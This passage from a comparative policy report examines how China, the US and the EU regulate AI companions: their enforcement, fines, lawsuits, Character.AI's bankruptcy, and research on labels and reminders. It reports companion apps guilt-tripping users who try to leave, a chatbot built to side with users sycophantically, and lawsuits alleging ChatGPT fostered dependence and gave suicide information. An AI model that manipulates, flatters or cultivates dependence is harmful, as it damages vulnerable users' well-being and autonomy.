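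The case shows that data protection law is a practical tool, because a regulator can act against a companion without proving that anybody became dependent on it. But the law is limited, because a company could satisfy the authority on all three points, with a proper legal basis, a complete privacy notice and reliable age checks, and still design a virtual partner that made adults feel guilty for logging off.

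### What the European Parliament wants

In November 2025, the European Parliament asked for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions across the EU, with parents able to give permission from the age of 13. The resolution doesn't bind companies or member states. Its proposed limits depend only on age, while China's rules also depend on the type of companion. Under the Parliament's plan, a 17-year-old could have a virtual boyfriend, which China prohibits at that age. A 14-year-old would need a parent's permission even for a companion that only talked about football, but could use one in China without permission.

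Some members of the Parliament also want the AI Act to list companions as "high-risk", 段 and colleagues report. Before selling a companion, providers would then have to manage its risks, document the system and arrange human oversight. This would suit products whose harm builds up slowly, because companies would have to look for dependence in advance and regulators could act before an injury. A general chatbot that some people use as a companion would again be difficult to classify.

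The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill part of the gap for adults. The European Commission consulted on addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation in 2025, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Parliament and the member states would still have to approve it, so it creates no duties for companion services yet. To help fill the gap, the Act should address emotional pressure in conversation as well as misleading buttons and endless feeds.

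### The rules side by side

The table leaves out the smaller state laws. It lists California's two statutes separately because most of the second one doesn't take effect until July 2027.

| Law | Services | Minors | Reminders | Crisis response | Design limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Companion Measures | AI services with sustained emotional interaction | No virtual partners or relatives; minors' mode; guardian's consent under 14 | Every two hours for everyone | Calming messages; in serious cases, intervention and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | No inducing dependence or harmful emotional manipulation at any age |
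| New York's 2025 law | Systems designed to simulate a relationship, with memory and uninvited emotional questions | No separate rules | At the start and every three hours for everyone | Referral to a crisis service | None |
| New York's 2026 law, from January 2027 | Nearly all conversational generative AI | Twelve prohibited kinds of feature | None of its own | None of its own, but no discouraging minors from seeking help | No simulated relationships or flattery, unless the operator has established that the user is an adult |
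| California's SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs | Limits on sexual content for known minors | Every three hours for known minors | Referral to a crisis service; published protocol | None on dependence |
| Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | The same chatbots | One hour per session and two hours a day by default | Periodic notices during long use | Referral; in imminent danger, a parental alert or direct access to a crisis line | No romance, excessive flattery or encouragement of emotional reliance with children |
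| Washington's HB 2225, from January 2027 | Companion chatbots | Limits on sexual content and manipulation | Hourly for minors; every three hours for adults | Protocol and referral, including for eating disorders | No romantic imitation, guilt or excessive praise with minors |
| EU AI Act | AI systems in general | No harmful exploitation of age | Disclosure by the first interaction; no fixed interval | No specific duty | No manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm |

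### Individual choice or social values?

Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, attributes such differences to how American and Chinese law view the user. In Xin's view, American law treats AI as a neutral tool and its user as a rational individual who can decide how close to get to it, so the law intervenes only in extreme cases. Xin calls this approach "procedural defence". Chinese law, by contrast, treats users as vulnerable people with families and social ties, and requires companies to design certain values into the product.

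The New York law of 2025 and SB 243 require services to give a suicidal user a crisis line's telephone number, and the user decides whether to call. The Chinese draft that Xin studied required services to bring in a human employee and the user's guardian or emergency contact.

Xin also cites provisions that California removed from SB 243 before passing it. The original bill would have prohibited operators from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals to make them use the service more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention. Another deleted clause would have required independent audits, which business groups opposed as expensive and not necessarily effective. Xin sees these changes as evidence of a conflict between commercial interests and protecting users.

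American constitutional law is another part of the explanation. Xin points to court decisions that treat computer code as speech and protect platforms' choices about what to show. A state that regulates how a chatbot talks therefore has to consider the First Amendment, which does not constrain the CAC. But the constitutional limits are unsettled. 段 and colleagues describe a Florida case in which a federal judge declined, at an early stage, to accept that a language model's output is automatically protected speech.

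Xin's account fits the 2025 laws well but the 2026 laws much less well. Adam's Law restores independent audits and discourages emotional reliance, and both measures are close to the protections that Xin says were lost. It relies on parents to decide how long their children use a companion and whether the companion remembers them. New York bans chatbots from pretending to be a minor's friend. The legislators who wrote these rules plainly did not see teenagers as rational consumers who need only a notice.

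The Chinese rules have also changed since the December 2025 draft, which Xin compared with American statutes. The final Measures dropped both the human takeover provision and the ban on simulating older users' relatives. On simulating relatives, the final text gives more weight to individual choice than the draft did.

Much of Xin's contrast still holds for adults. A Californian company may design a virtual partner to make a 30-year-old dependent without breaking SB 243, as long as it meets the law's duties on disclosure and self-harm. The Companion Measures prohibit that design goal for users of any age. They also require training data to reflect "socialist core values", a requirement with no equivalent in the American laws. Xin presents embedding values in this way as protection for users, but acknowledges that people's values differ and that intervention can conflict with their autonomy.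 This objection is especially strong for the political values, because they don't protect lonely users.

Current law therefore differs by age as well as by country. China and several American states now try to shape minors' relationships with chatbots, while most American states still largely let adults decide for themselves. But some restrictions also reach adults. From January, a New York operator may not provide a virtual romantic partner to any user whose age it hasn't checked, even if that user is an adult.

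## Who enforces the rules, and what does a breach cost?

China controls AI companions and digital humans mainly through reports to regulators, checks by app stores and orders to suspend a service. In the United States, state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and private claimants mostly go to court after something has gone wrong. The EU leaves most enforcement to national authorities, which can impose far larger fines than China's companion rules allow.

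### Chinese checks before and after launch

The Companion Measures don't require the CAC to approve the security assessment that a provider submits at launch. But under Article 25, as translated by シティユーワ法律事務所, app stores must reject, flag, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. A company that depends on app stores therefore can't easily launch without submitting the assessment, though a service that runs only on its own website avoids the app store check.

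Provincial officials review the assessment reports every year and can inspect a company's premises if it has skipped an assessment. Regulators can summon a company's legal representative or most senior manager to an interview after a security incident or if they find a fairly serious risk. The company must then correct the problem.

The rules on generative AI impose a stricter check. 黄 advises retailers to confirm that a supplier offering generative AI to the public has filed or registered its model. For a public chatbot, this filing works much like a licence, because officials examine the model before adding it to the public list.

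The companion assessment is weaker because the company writes it. An official can read that a service has a plan for suicidal users, but the assessment won't show how the companion behaves in a real crisis unless someone tests the companion.

### Fines in the Chinese rules

Article 24 of the April draft sets three levels of penalty, according to CTILS. Regulators would begin with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the violation by a deadline. If the company refused to comply or the circumstances were serious, they would suspend the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine would rise to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan only if the violation both endangered people's lives or health and had harmful consequences.

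The Companion Measures use the same amounts, which Latham & Watkins convert to roughly $1,500 to $30,000. These fines apply only where no other law or administrative regulation sets a penalty. Mondaq warns advertisers that they could face heavier penalties under other laws than under the April draft.

China's Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. A company could face such a fine if it trained its model on users' intimate conversations without separate consent, or built an avatar from a singer's face scans without asking her.

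The amounts in the April draft may still change. Regulators removed the fines from the generative AI measures between the draft and the final version, but kept the power to suspend a service (PwC China, 2023, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*). When they finalized the companion rules, they added fines.

Chinese law also provides for compensation for harm, for example when a company copies someone's face or voice. Xinhua reports that under the September 2026 court guidelines, users can be liable too if they deliberately prompt an AI system to produce material that violates someone's rights.

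### American enforcers

Only the attorney general enforces New York's 2025 AI companion law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703* (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $15,000 per day. Penalties go into a suicide prevention fund. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a violation or prevent one that an operator is about to commit.

California's SB 243 creates a private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for a regulator. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), a person who has suffered "injury in fact" can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They can also seek reasonable legal fees and an injunction. The $1,000 is a minimum, although the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims describes it as "up to $1,000 per violation". The firm is right that many small claims could add up to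 a large one.

The penalties for missing labels are lower. New York's synthetic performer law sets a penalty of $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which a large advertiser could treat as a minor expense. California's AI Transparency Act sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day of violation counts as a separate one.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive companion services under general consumer law, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It first obtains an order, and the company risks penalties if it breaks that order. The TAKE IT DOWN Act lets the agency seek a penalty the first time a platform fails to remove an intimate image. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children.

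### The EU's ceilings

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a company that breaks the transparency duties in Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €35 million or 7% for harmful manipulation and other prohibited practices, the same as for nudification systems. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in each case.

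National authorities set the actual fine and must consider how long the violation lasted, how many people it affected and how much harm it caused. They can also restrict a system or remove it from the market, much as China can close a service.

People can complain to an authority under the AI Act, but the Act gives them no right to damages. A separate directive on product liability partly fills this gap. It applies to products, expressly including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it covers medically confirmed psychological harm. A family in Berlin could therefore bring a claim over a defective AI companion without proving that its maker was negligent. They would still have to prove the defect and that it caused the harm, though the directive makes this easier in technically complex cases.

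### Thirty days without a disclosure

Suppose an update to a companion app accidentally removes the notice that users are talking to AI, and the company restores it after 30 days. The app has 500,000 users, all adults. The calculation for each jurisdiction treats all the users as living there.

The company has a worldwide annual turnover of €20 million and counts as medium-sized under EU law. People use the app every day, and the companion is realistic enough for a reasonable person to mistake it for a human. The last assumption matters because California's SB 243 requires a disclosure to adults only if such a mistake is likely. The company follows all the other rules, and nobody dies or suffers physical harm.

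| System | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| China, Companion Measures | One fine, if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious | Nothing to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), plus a possible order to stop the service |
| China, April draft, if adopted | The same scale, if the companion has a human appearance | The same range |
| New York, 2025 companion law | $15,000 × 30 days | Up to $450,000 |
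| California, SB 243 | $1,000 × number of injured users, with one violation each | $500,000 if 500 users were injured; $5 million if 5,000 were; $500 million if all were |
| EU, Article 50 | 3% of €20 million, because this is lower than €15 million | Up to €600,000 |

China would probably not add the two fines together, because its Administrative Penalty Law forbids fining a company twice for the same act. If the missing notice contributed to a user's death, the Chinese fine could rise to 200,000 yuan. New York's daily maximum would stay the same, while the family could sue in California for its actual losses.

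New York's figure is based on one violation per day for the missing notice. If every user counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $225 billion, which no court would plausibly accept.

The Californian figure is the least certain. A user who always knew the companion was artificial would struggle to show injury, while one who paid to subscribe because he thought a woman was writing to him would have a better claim. A court could also count several violations for each user, which would multiply the total. But many apps' terms require users to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator, and American courts often enforce such terms, which makes it harder to combine thousands of small claims.

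Only the EU's maximum fine depends on the size of the company. If its turnover were €1 billion, the EU maximum would rise to €30 million, but New York's maximum and the Chinese fine would stay the same. New York's penalty could therefore worry a start-up but would barely affect one of the largest AI companies, since even a full year of violations would cost at most about $5.5 million.

### Why a small Chinese fine can still matter

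In this example, a fine of 100,000 yuan comes to 0.2 yuan per user. If the company earned all of its €20 million in China, a 30-day order to stop the service would cost it about €1.6 million in revenue. That loss is more than a hundred times the fine, and it also exceeds the maximum in New York and the EU's ceiling for the same company.

Under Article 30 of the Companion Measures, regulators can suspend a company's new registrations before they fine it, when they issue a warning and an order to correct the problem. A young app that depends on new users could lose its investors during a suspension.

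Removal from app stores can have the same effect. A Hangzhou regulator had the stores remove the companion app EchoMe, which lost access to new customers for weeks, although no fine was reported.

Companies can challenge these orders in court, but under China's Administrative Litigation Law, a lawsuit doesn't normally suspend the order, so a company could lose most of its users before it wins its case. New York's attorney general has to persuade a judge before the state can stop a service. The Chinese system lets officials act faster against a dangerous product, but it also makes their mistakes more harmful and gives companies a strong reason to do whatever officials suggest.

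### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American case began with the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, in February 2024. He had formed a romantic and sexual relationship with a character on Character.AI, a companion service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She argued that they had released a defective product and failed to warn families of its dangers.

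Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output of the company's language model was speech, but she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech.

Judge Conway also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia could therefore challenge the lack of age checks, for example, without asking the court to judge each sentence the characters produced. 段 and colleagues conclude that AI companies don't have an automatic defence to product liability just because an AI generated the content.

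That conclusion is fair, but the ruling came from a single trial judge at an early stage of the case, and other courts don't have to follow it. Design is also hard to separate from expression in an AI companion. If a company trains a character to sound hurt whenever a user leaves, the training is a design choice, but the harm comes through the character's words.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case, along with similar lawsuits from other states, on undisclosed terms. The settlement spared the families a long trial, but it meant that no appeals court ruled on Judge Conway's reasoning.

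### The suits against OpenAI

The lawsuits against OpenAI apply the same arguments to a general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine's parents sued the company in a California court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son's death. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his dependence, discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him information about suicide methods. Their claims included defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

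OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Most of the companion laws require crisis referrals, but a service can repeatedly provide a helpline number and still continue a dangerous conversation.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. Four concerned people who died by suicide, and three were from people who said ChatGPT had caused or worsened delusions or other psychological harm. Most of the seven users were adults, so laws that protect only minors would not have helped them.

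SB 243 was not yet in force when these people were harmed. The suits rely mostly on older law, so a company can face a large claim even in a state without a companion statute. A statute still helps later claimants, who can point to a specific duty that the company failed to meet. Causation will remain hard to prove, especially if a user was already seriously ill.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

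Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under American law, such a filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. People with unpaid claims must then seek a share of whatever money is left.

Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won its app, brand and AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a licence to some of its technology. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023.

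The buyer was a new company whose owner Character.AI tried to keep secret. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge made Character.AI name the investment firm behind the bid, Octave Advisors. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale because of the chat histories. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18.

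That promise depends on the accuracy of the company's age records. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 would probably still be counted as an adult. The court should require the buyer to delete accounts that appear to belong to children, whatever age the user gave.

A court hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the sale of Character.AI goes ahead (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). Buyers in bankruptcy sales usually receive the assets free of most old claims. The app could therefore continue under a new owner while people it harmed earlier are left to claim against a former owner with little money.

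### Control before release or liability after harm?

Families who sue can demand internal emails and test results, which can reveal evidence that a regulator would never see in a company's own safety report. They can also receive compensation, which a Chinese fine doesn't give them. Companies risk large awards even over dangers that no legislator thought of.

But a lawsuit usually starts after someone has been hurt, and a start-up that may run out of money within two years has less reason to fear having to pay damages in five years. Character.AI's bankruptcy illustrates this weakness. Compulsory insurance for large companion services would help, because injured users could still receive compensation after a bankruptcy and insurers would have a reason to examine the product.

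Checks before release are better at catching obvious omissions, such as a missing crisis plan or age check. They are less useful against dependence that develops over months. They also give officials influence over what a product may say, and in China the same officials enforce political censorship. A democratic country could adopt the safety assessment without the content rules.

The Chinese and Western approaches overlap. Adam's Law will require risk assessments and independent audits in California from July 2027, and Chinese courts already award damages for copied voices. The best combination for AI companions would be a short safety test before launch, continued reporting afterwards, and a right to sue if the company ignored what it found.

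### The federal effort to preempt state laws

Much American enforcement depends on state laws that the Trump administration has tried to restrict. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Republicans tried again to block state enforcement that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

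On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order asked presidential advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

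The order's exception for child safety is narrow. Under it, the advisers' proposal was not supposed to override otherwise lawful state rules that protect children. The exception appears only in the instructions for that proposal, so it doesn't expressly stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. It also doesn't cover protections for adults. In SB 243, for example, the three-hour reminders for minors would fit the exception much better than the general rule on disclosing that a chatbot is AI.

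An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. New York and California can therefore keep enforcing their AI companion laws unless a court stops them.

A bipartisan House proposal in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that it targeted state laws on AI development. A rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves would probably have survived because it governs the finished product, while a rule requiring a company to retrain its model would have been easier to challenge. By late September, there was little chance of significant action on AI before the elections, according to News From The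 States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

The November elections made broad preemption less likely. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), Democrats won 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, and candidates from both parties campaigned on children's safety with chatbots. From January, Republicans won't be able to pass a preemption bill without Democratic votes. Until then, they could still try to attach one to other legislation.

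Democrats can't easily pass strict national rules either. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. Overriding one takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If every member voted, Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate.

Rules for children are the most likely area of agreement, since the president's order exempts them. The main dispute would then be whether federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed or a single standard that replaces state laws. Companies want a single standard so they don't have to follow 15 or more different state laws. But it would also remove state protections that Congress left out, so a national minimum would be safer while legislators are still learning which rules work.

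## Do labels, reminders and limits on minors reduce harm?

A clear warning reduces a deepfake's influence, but much of it remains, and social media platforms still miss many fakes. In the largest test so far, telling people that a chatbot is AI had no measurable effect, and nobody seems to have published a test of break reminders. The best evidence on AI companions concerns design tactics that keep users talking. There is much less evidence for time limits or bans on virtual partners for minors.

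### Do people rely on a video they know is fake?

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. A fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe in the first two, and a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat in the third. Some viewers first read a warning that the video was a deepfake.

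In the second experiment, 86.5% of the viewers who got no warning judged the official guilty because of the deepfake, compared with 47.1% of those who read the warning. A control group watched a version with the confession drowned out by slot machine noise, and 10.4% gave the video as a reason for thinking him guilty. The warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's effect. In the third experiment, it reduced the share who believed the confession from 87.5% to 56%.

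Even viewers who believed the warning often relied on the video. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning said they thought the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that the official was guilty.

The groups were small, and the fictional setting may have exaggerated this result. Viewers had almost no other evidence about the official, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story they had to judge. Someone who sees a fake video of their own mayor, by contrast, can check the news.

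Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which reports two much larger British experiments of 1,250 people each. In the deepfake video, a witness accused a politician of causing a hit-and-run crash. The warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in guilt ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second. Viewers who read the warning still blamed the politician more than people who saw no video. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had fraud convictions, but this and the warning together only halved the video's effect.

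Both teams showed the warning before the video, and Spearing and colleagues kept it on screen for at least five seconds. They point out that ordinary labels are often subtle and may go unnoticed. A small tag in the corner of a phone screen would probably work less well.

Wrong labels also do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky told viewers that a genuine video of the confession was a deepfake, the share who judged the official guilty based on the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The same mistake would help a politician who was filmed doing something wrong. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also made people trust the genuine video less, so the researchers advise against such reminders.

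Labels may not protect the person in the video either. PsyPost describes American and Dutch experiments in which fake speeches by Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma harmed their reputations even among viewers who recognised the fakes. This is a good reason to keep consent rules alongside labels.

### Labels on arguments and advertisements

AI labels appear to do even less to weaken a written argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested AI-written messages, each about one of four public policies. Some readers were told that an AI model had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the messages shifted the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost ten percentage points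 on average. The AI label made no difference to the shift, although most readers believed the label.

This result is less worrying than the one for deepfakes, because an argument for paying student athletes can be good whoever wrote it, while a faked confession is worthless as evidence. Readers can still learn about the author from the labels the EU requires on AI-written articles, even if the labels don't change their opinions.

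TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* describes an industry test of four kinds of label on 900 Americans. All four made viewers more aware that AI had helped make the advertisement, and none reduced any measure of its performance. The result is reassuring for companies covered by New York's synthetic performer law, but it gives little sign that the law will make shoppers more sceptical, if that is its purpose.

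### What labels do to everything else in the feed

An "AI-generated" label describes how a picture or post was made, but people may treat it as a judgement about whether the content is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) showed people 24 simulated social media posts that combined true or false claims with real or AI-made images. Labels made people less likely to believe true claims that came with an AI image, and more likely to believe false claims that came with a real, unlabelled photograph.

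In another experiment, with more than 400 people, an AI label on science posts made misinformation seem more credible and reduced trust in correct information, according to The Debrief. Labels affected the credibility of false claims differently in the two experiments, perhaps because one tested images and the other science posts. But in both, labels made people trust correct information less.

Labelling can also make the fakes that a platform misses more convincing. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested Instagram-style posts in Germany. People who had seen some labelled images found unlabelled ones slightly more authentic. This effect was about one-fifth as large as the direct effect of a label.

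If a platform labels one deepfake in three, the two unlabelled ones would together gain about two-fifths as much credibility as the labelled one loses. On this rough estimate, partial labelling still does more good than harm.

It is less clear whether people notice small labels while scrolling. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recorded participants' brain activity and eye movements as they judged faces. A label in the bottom-right corner changed where participants looked but didn't make them look for longer. They couldn't reliably tell AI-made faces from human-made ones, and when the label was wrong, their responses tended to follow it. People can therefore notice a corner label in a laboratory, where little else competes for their attention.

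### How often platforms apply labels

A label can only work if someone adds it. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. They collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 by hand. Among posts on sensitive subjects such as elections and public health, they identified 43 deepfakes, and only 14 (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

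The researchers also uploaded material from ten popular AI tools with its machine-readable marks intact. The platforms labelled 61% of it. This should have been the easy part, since the software only had to read the marks.

Even when a post has an AI label, the label can be hard to find. On Instagram, only 60% of the labels were visible without opening the post's description, compared with 82% on YouTube.

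Audits from 2025 and 2026 suggest that labelling has improved. In June 2025, AI Forensics found that about half of the AI content it saw on TikTok had no label, and that creators had added all but one of the labels it did find (*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, 2025). In an October 2025 audit, Indicator, a publication about online deception, found labels on 169 of its 516 test posts. When it repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

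These audits used different tools and posts, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The 2026 audit of the four platforms took place before 2 December, when the EU's marking duty began to apply to older AI systems. Repeating it in 2027 would be a fairer test of Article 50.

China publishes much larger figures, but they are harder to interpret. On 1 September 2026 Beijing's internet regulator said that companies had labelled 597 billion items when AI generated them and more than 800 million during distribution, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). The regulator didn't report how many items lacked a required label, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

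Other evidence from China is mixed. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that regulators penalised three platforms in April. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), from the newsletter ocpl, describes many obviously AI-made videos on WeChat and Rednote that still had no label in early June. It also describes platforms wrongly flagging human work, and artists livestreaming themselves at work to prove they don't use AI. Shops on Taobao sell tools that remove watermarks.

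### Does it help to hear "this is an AI"?

Laws on AI companions in China, New York and California require services to tell at least some users that their companion is a machine. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this notice on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw a banner throughout the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human."

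The banner had no detectable effect. People who saw it trusted the chatbot as much as those who didn't, felt equally sure they were in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or change their behaviour.

Other groups saw a stronger warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it again (differences of 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). But this warning didn't make them more willing to repair the relationship either.

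The conversations lasted only eight turns, and the researchers didn't measure emotional attachment, so the experiment can't show whether reminders help someone who has talked to a companion for months. It still casts doubt on laws that require reminders, because participants could see the banner during the whole conversation, whereas New York requires a notice only at the start and every three hours. People who choose an AI companion also usually know that it's an AI, so the notice gives them no new information.

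The wording of a reminder may matter more than its frequency. China's Companion Measures require providers to tell excessively dependent users that AI is generating the replies, which is close to the message that had no effect. There is slightly better evidence for warning users about how the companion behaves, such as its tendency to agree with everything.

In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders might even be harmful. They worry that a reminder could worsen the distress of someone who is already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

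They also worry about privacy, because people may confide more after a reminder that no human is listening, but the law doesn't protect these conversations as it does those with a doctor or lawyer (WUWM, 2026).

These risks are plausible, but the paper does not report an experiment and can't show how often they occur. According to Michigan State University (2026), the paper calls for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. That research would be relevant to Connecticut and Washington, which require hourly reminders for minors.

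Break reminders have even less evidence behind them. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in August 2025 (9to5Mac, 2025), but doesn't seem to have published figures on whether people stop chatting when reminded. An article in Tech Policy Press praises China's two-hour reminder for interrupting the absorbed state in which people come to rely too much on a chatbot. The theory is reasonable, but no one appears to have published a test of a break reminder after two or three hours of chatting.

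### Do companions make people lonely?

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries in 2026. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. As with the 2025 Chinese survey, the results don't show whether using AI this way causes loneliness or the reverse.

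*Living with AI Companions* (2026) is more informative because it followed the same people over time. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, which the study linked to spending less time with other people. The study adjusted for users who dropped out but couldn't rule out other causes. A divorce, for instance, could make someone unhappy, reduce their social life and lead them to a chatbot.

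Experiments can show cause and effect, but only for the factors researchers assign at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They collected more than 300,000 messages over four weeks.

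Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text ones at reducing loneliness and dependence, but that advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence.

The trial's most quoted result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, so this result is a correlation and doesn't prove that a two-hour limit would make anyone less lonely. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

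In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to talk to the companion app Replika daily for three weeks or, as a comparison group, to play word games daily for the same period. The app had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

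A trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect, and three weeks of assigned chats differ from an attachment that someone seeks out. Still, the trial weakens the claim that companions are addictive for everyone. Serious harm may be concentrated in a small group and not show up in an average. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes teenagers who blamed their chatbot use for lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. Their accounts show that some users struggle badly, but can't establish how common this is.

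### Designs that keep people talking

The causal evidence about how companions behave is stronger. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how relationship-seeking an AI model was. In trials with 3,532 people, the relationship-seeking versions increased attachment. Over four weeks, people enjoyed these versions less, but their attachment grew.

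Participants became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model, so banning only the most extreme declarations of love might leave that design on the market. But the researchers caution that attachment isn't always harmful, since the novelty also fades in healthy human relationships.

De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had an AI model play the user, exchange a few messages and say goodbye, and collected 200 replies from each app. Roughly 40% of the replies were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty, others hinted at something the user would miss, and others ignored the goodbye. According to the review, five of the six apps used such tactics.

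In follow-up experiments with American adults, these replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as a neutral reply did. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. Many people may therefore have stayed without wanting to, which the laws in Washington and Oregon try to prevent for minors.

But the experiments measured extra messages and minutes in short conversations. They didn't show that the tactics make people dependent over months, and the participants weren't children. China's rule that a service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave has the same kind of support.

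Some tactics are much gentler. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that ended every reply with another question. One companion told a user who was leaving for school that it wanted to hear about his day that evening. A ban on guilt wouldn't cover that message, which a caring parent could also send. New York's ban on uninvited questions about a minor's feelings might cover some of the closing questions.

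### Age checks and China's gaming limits

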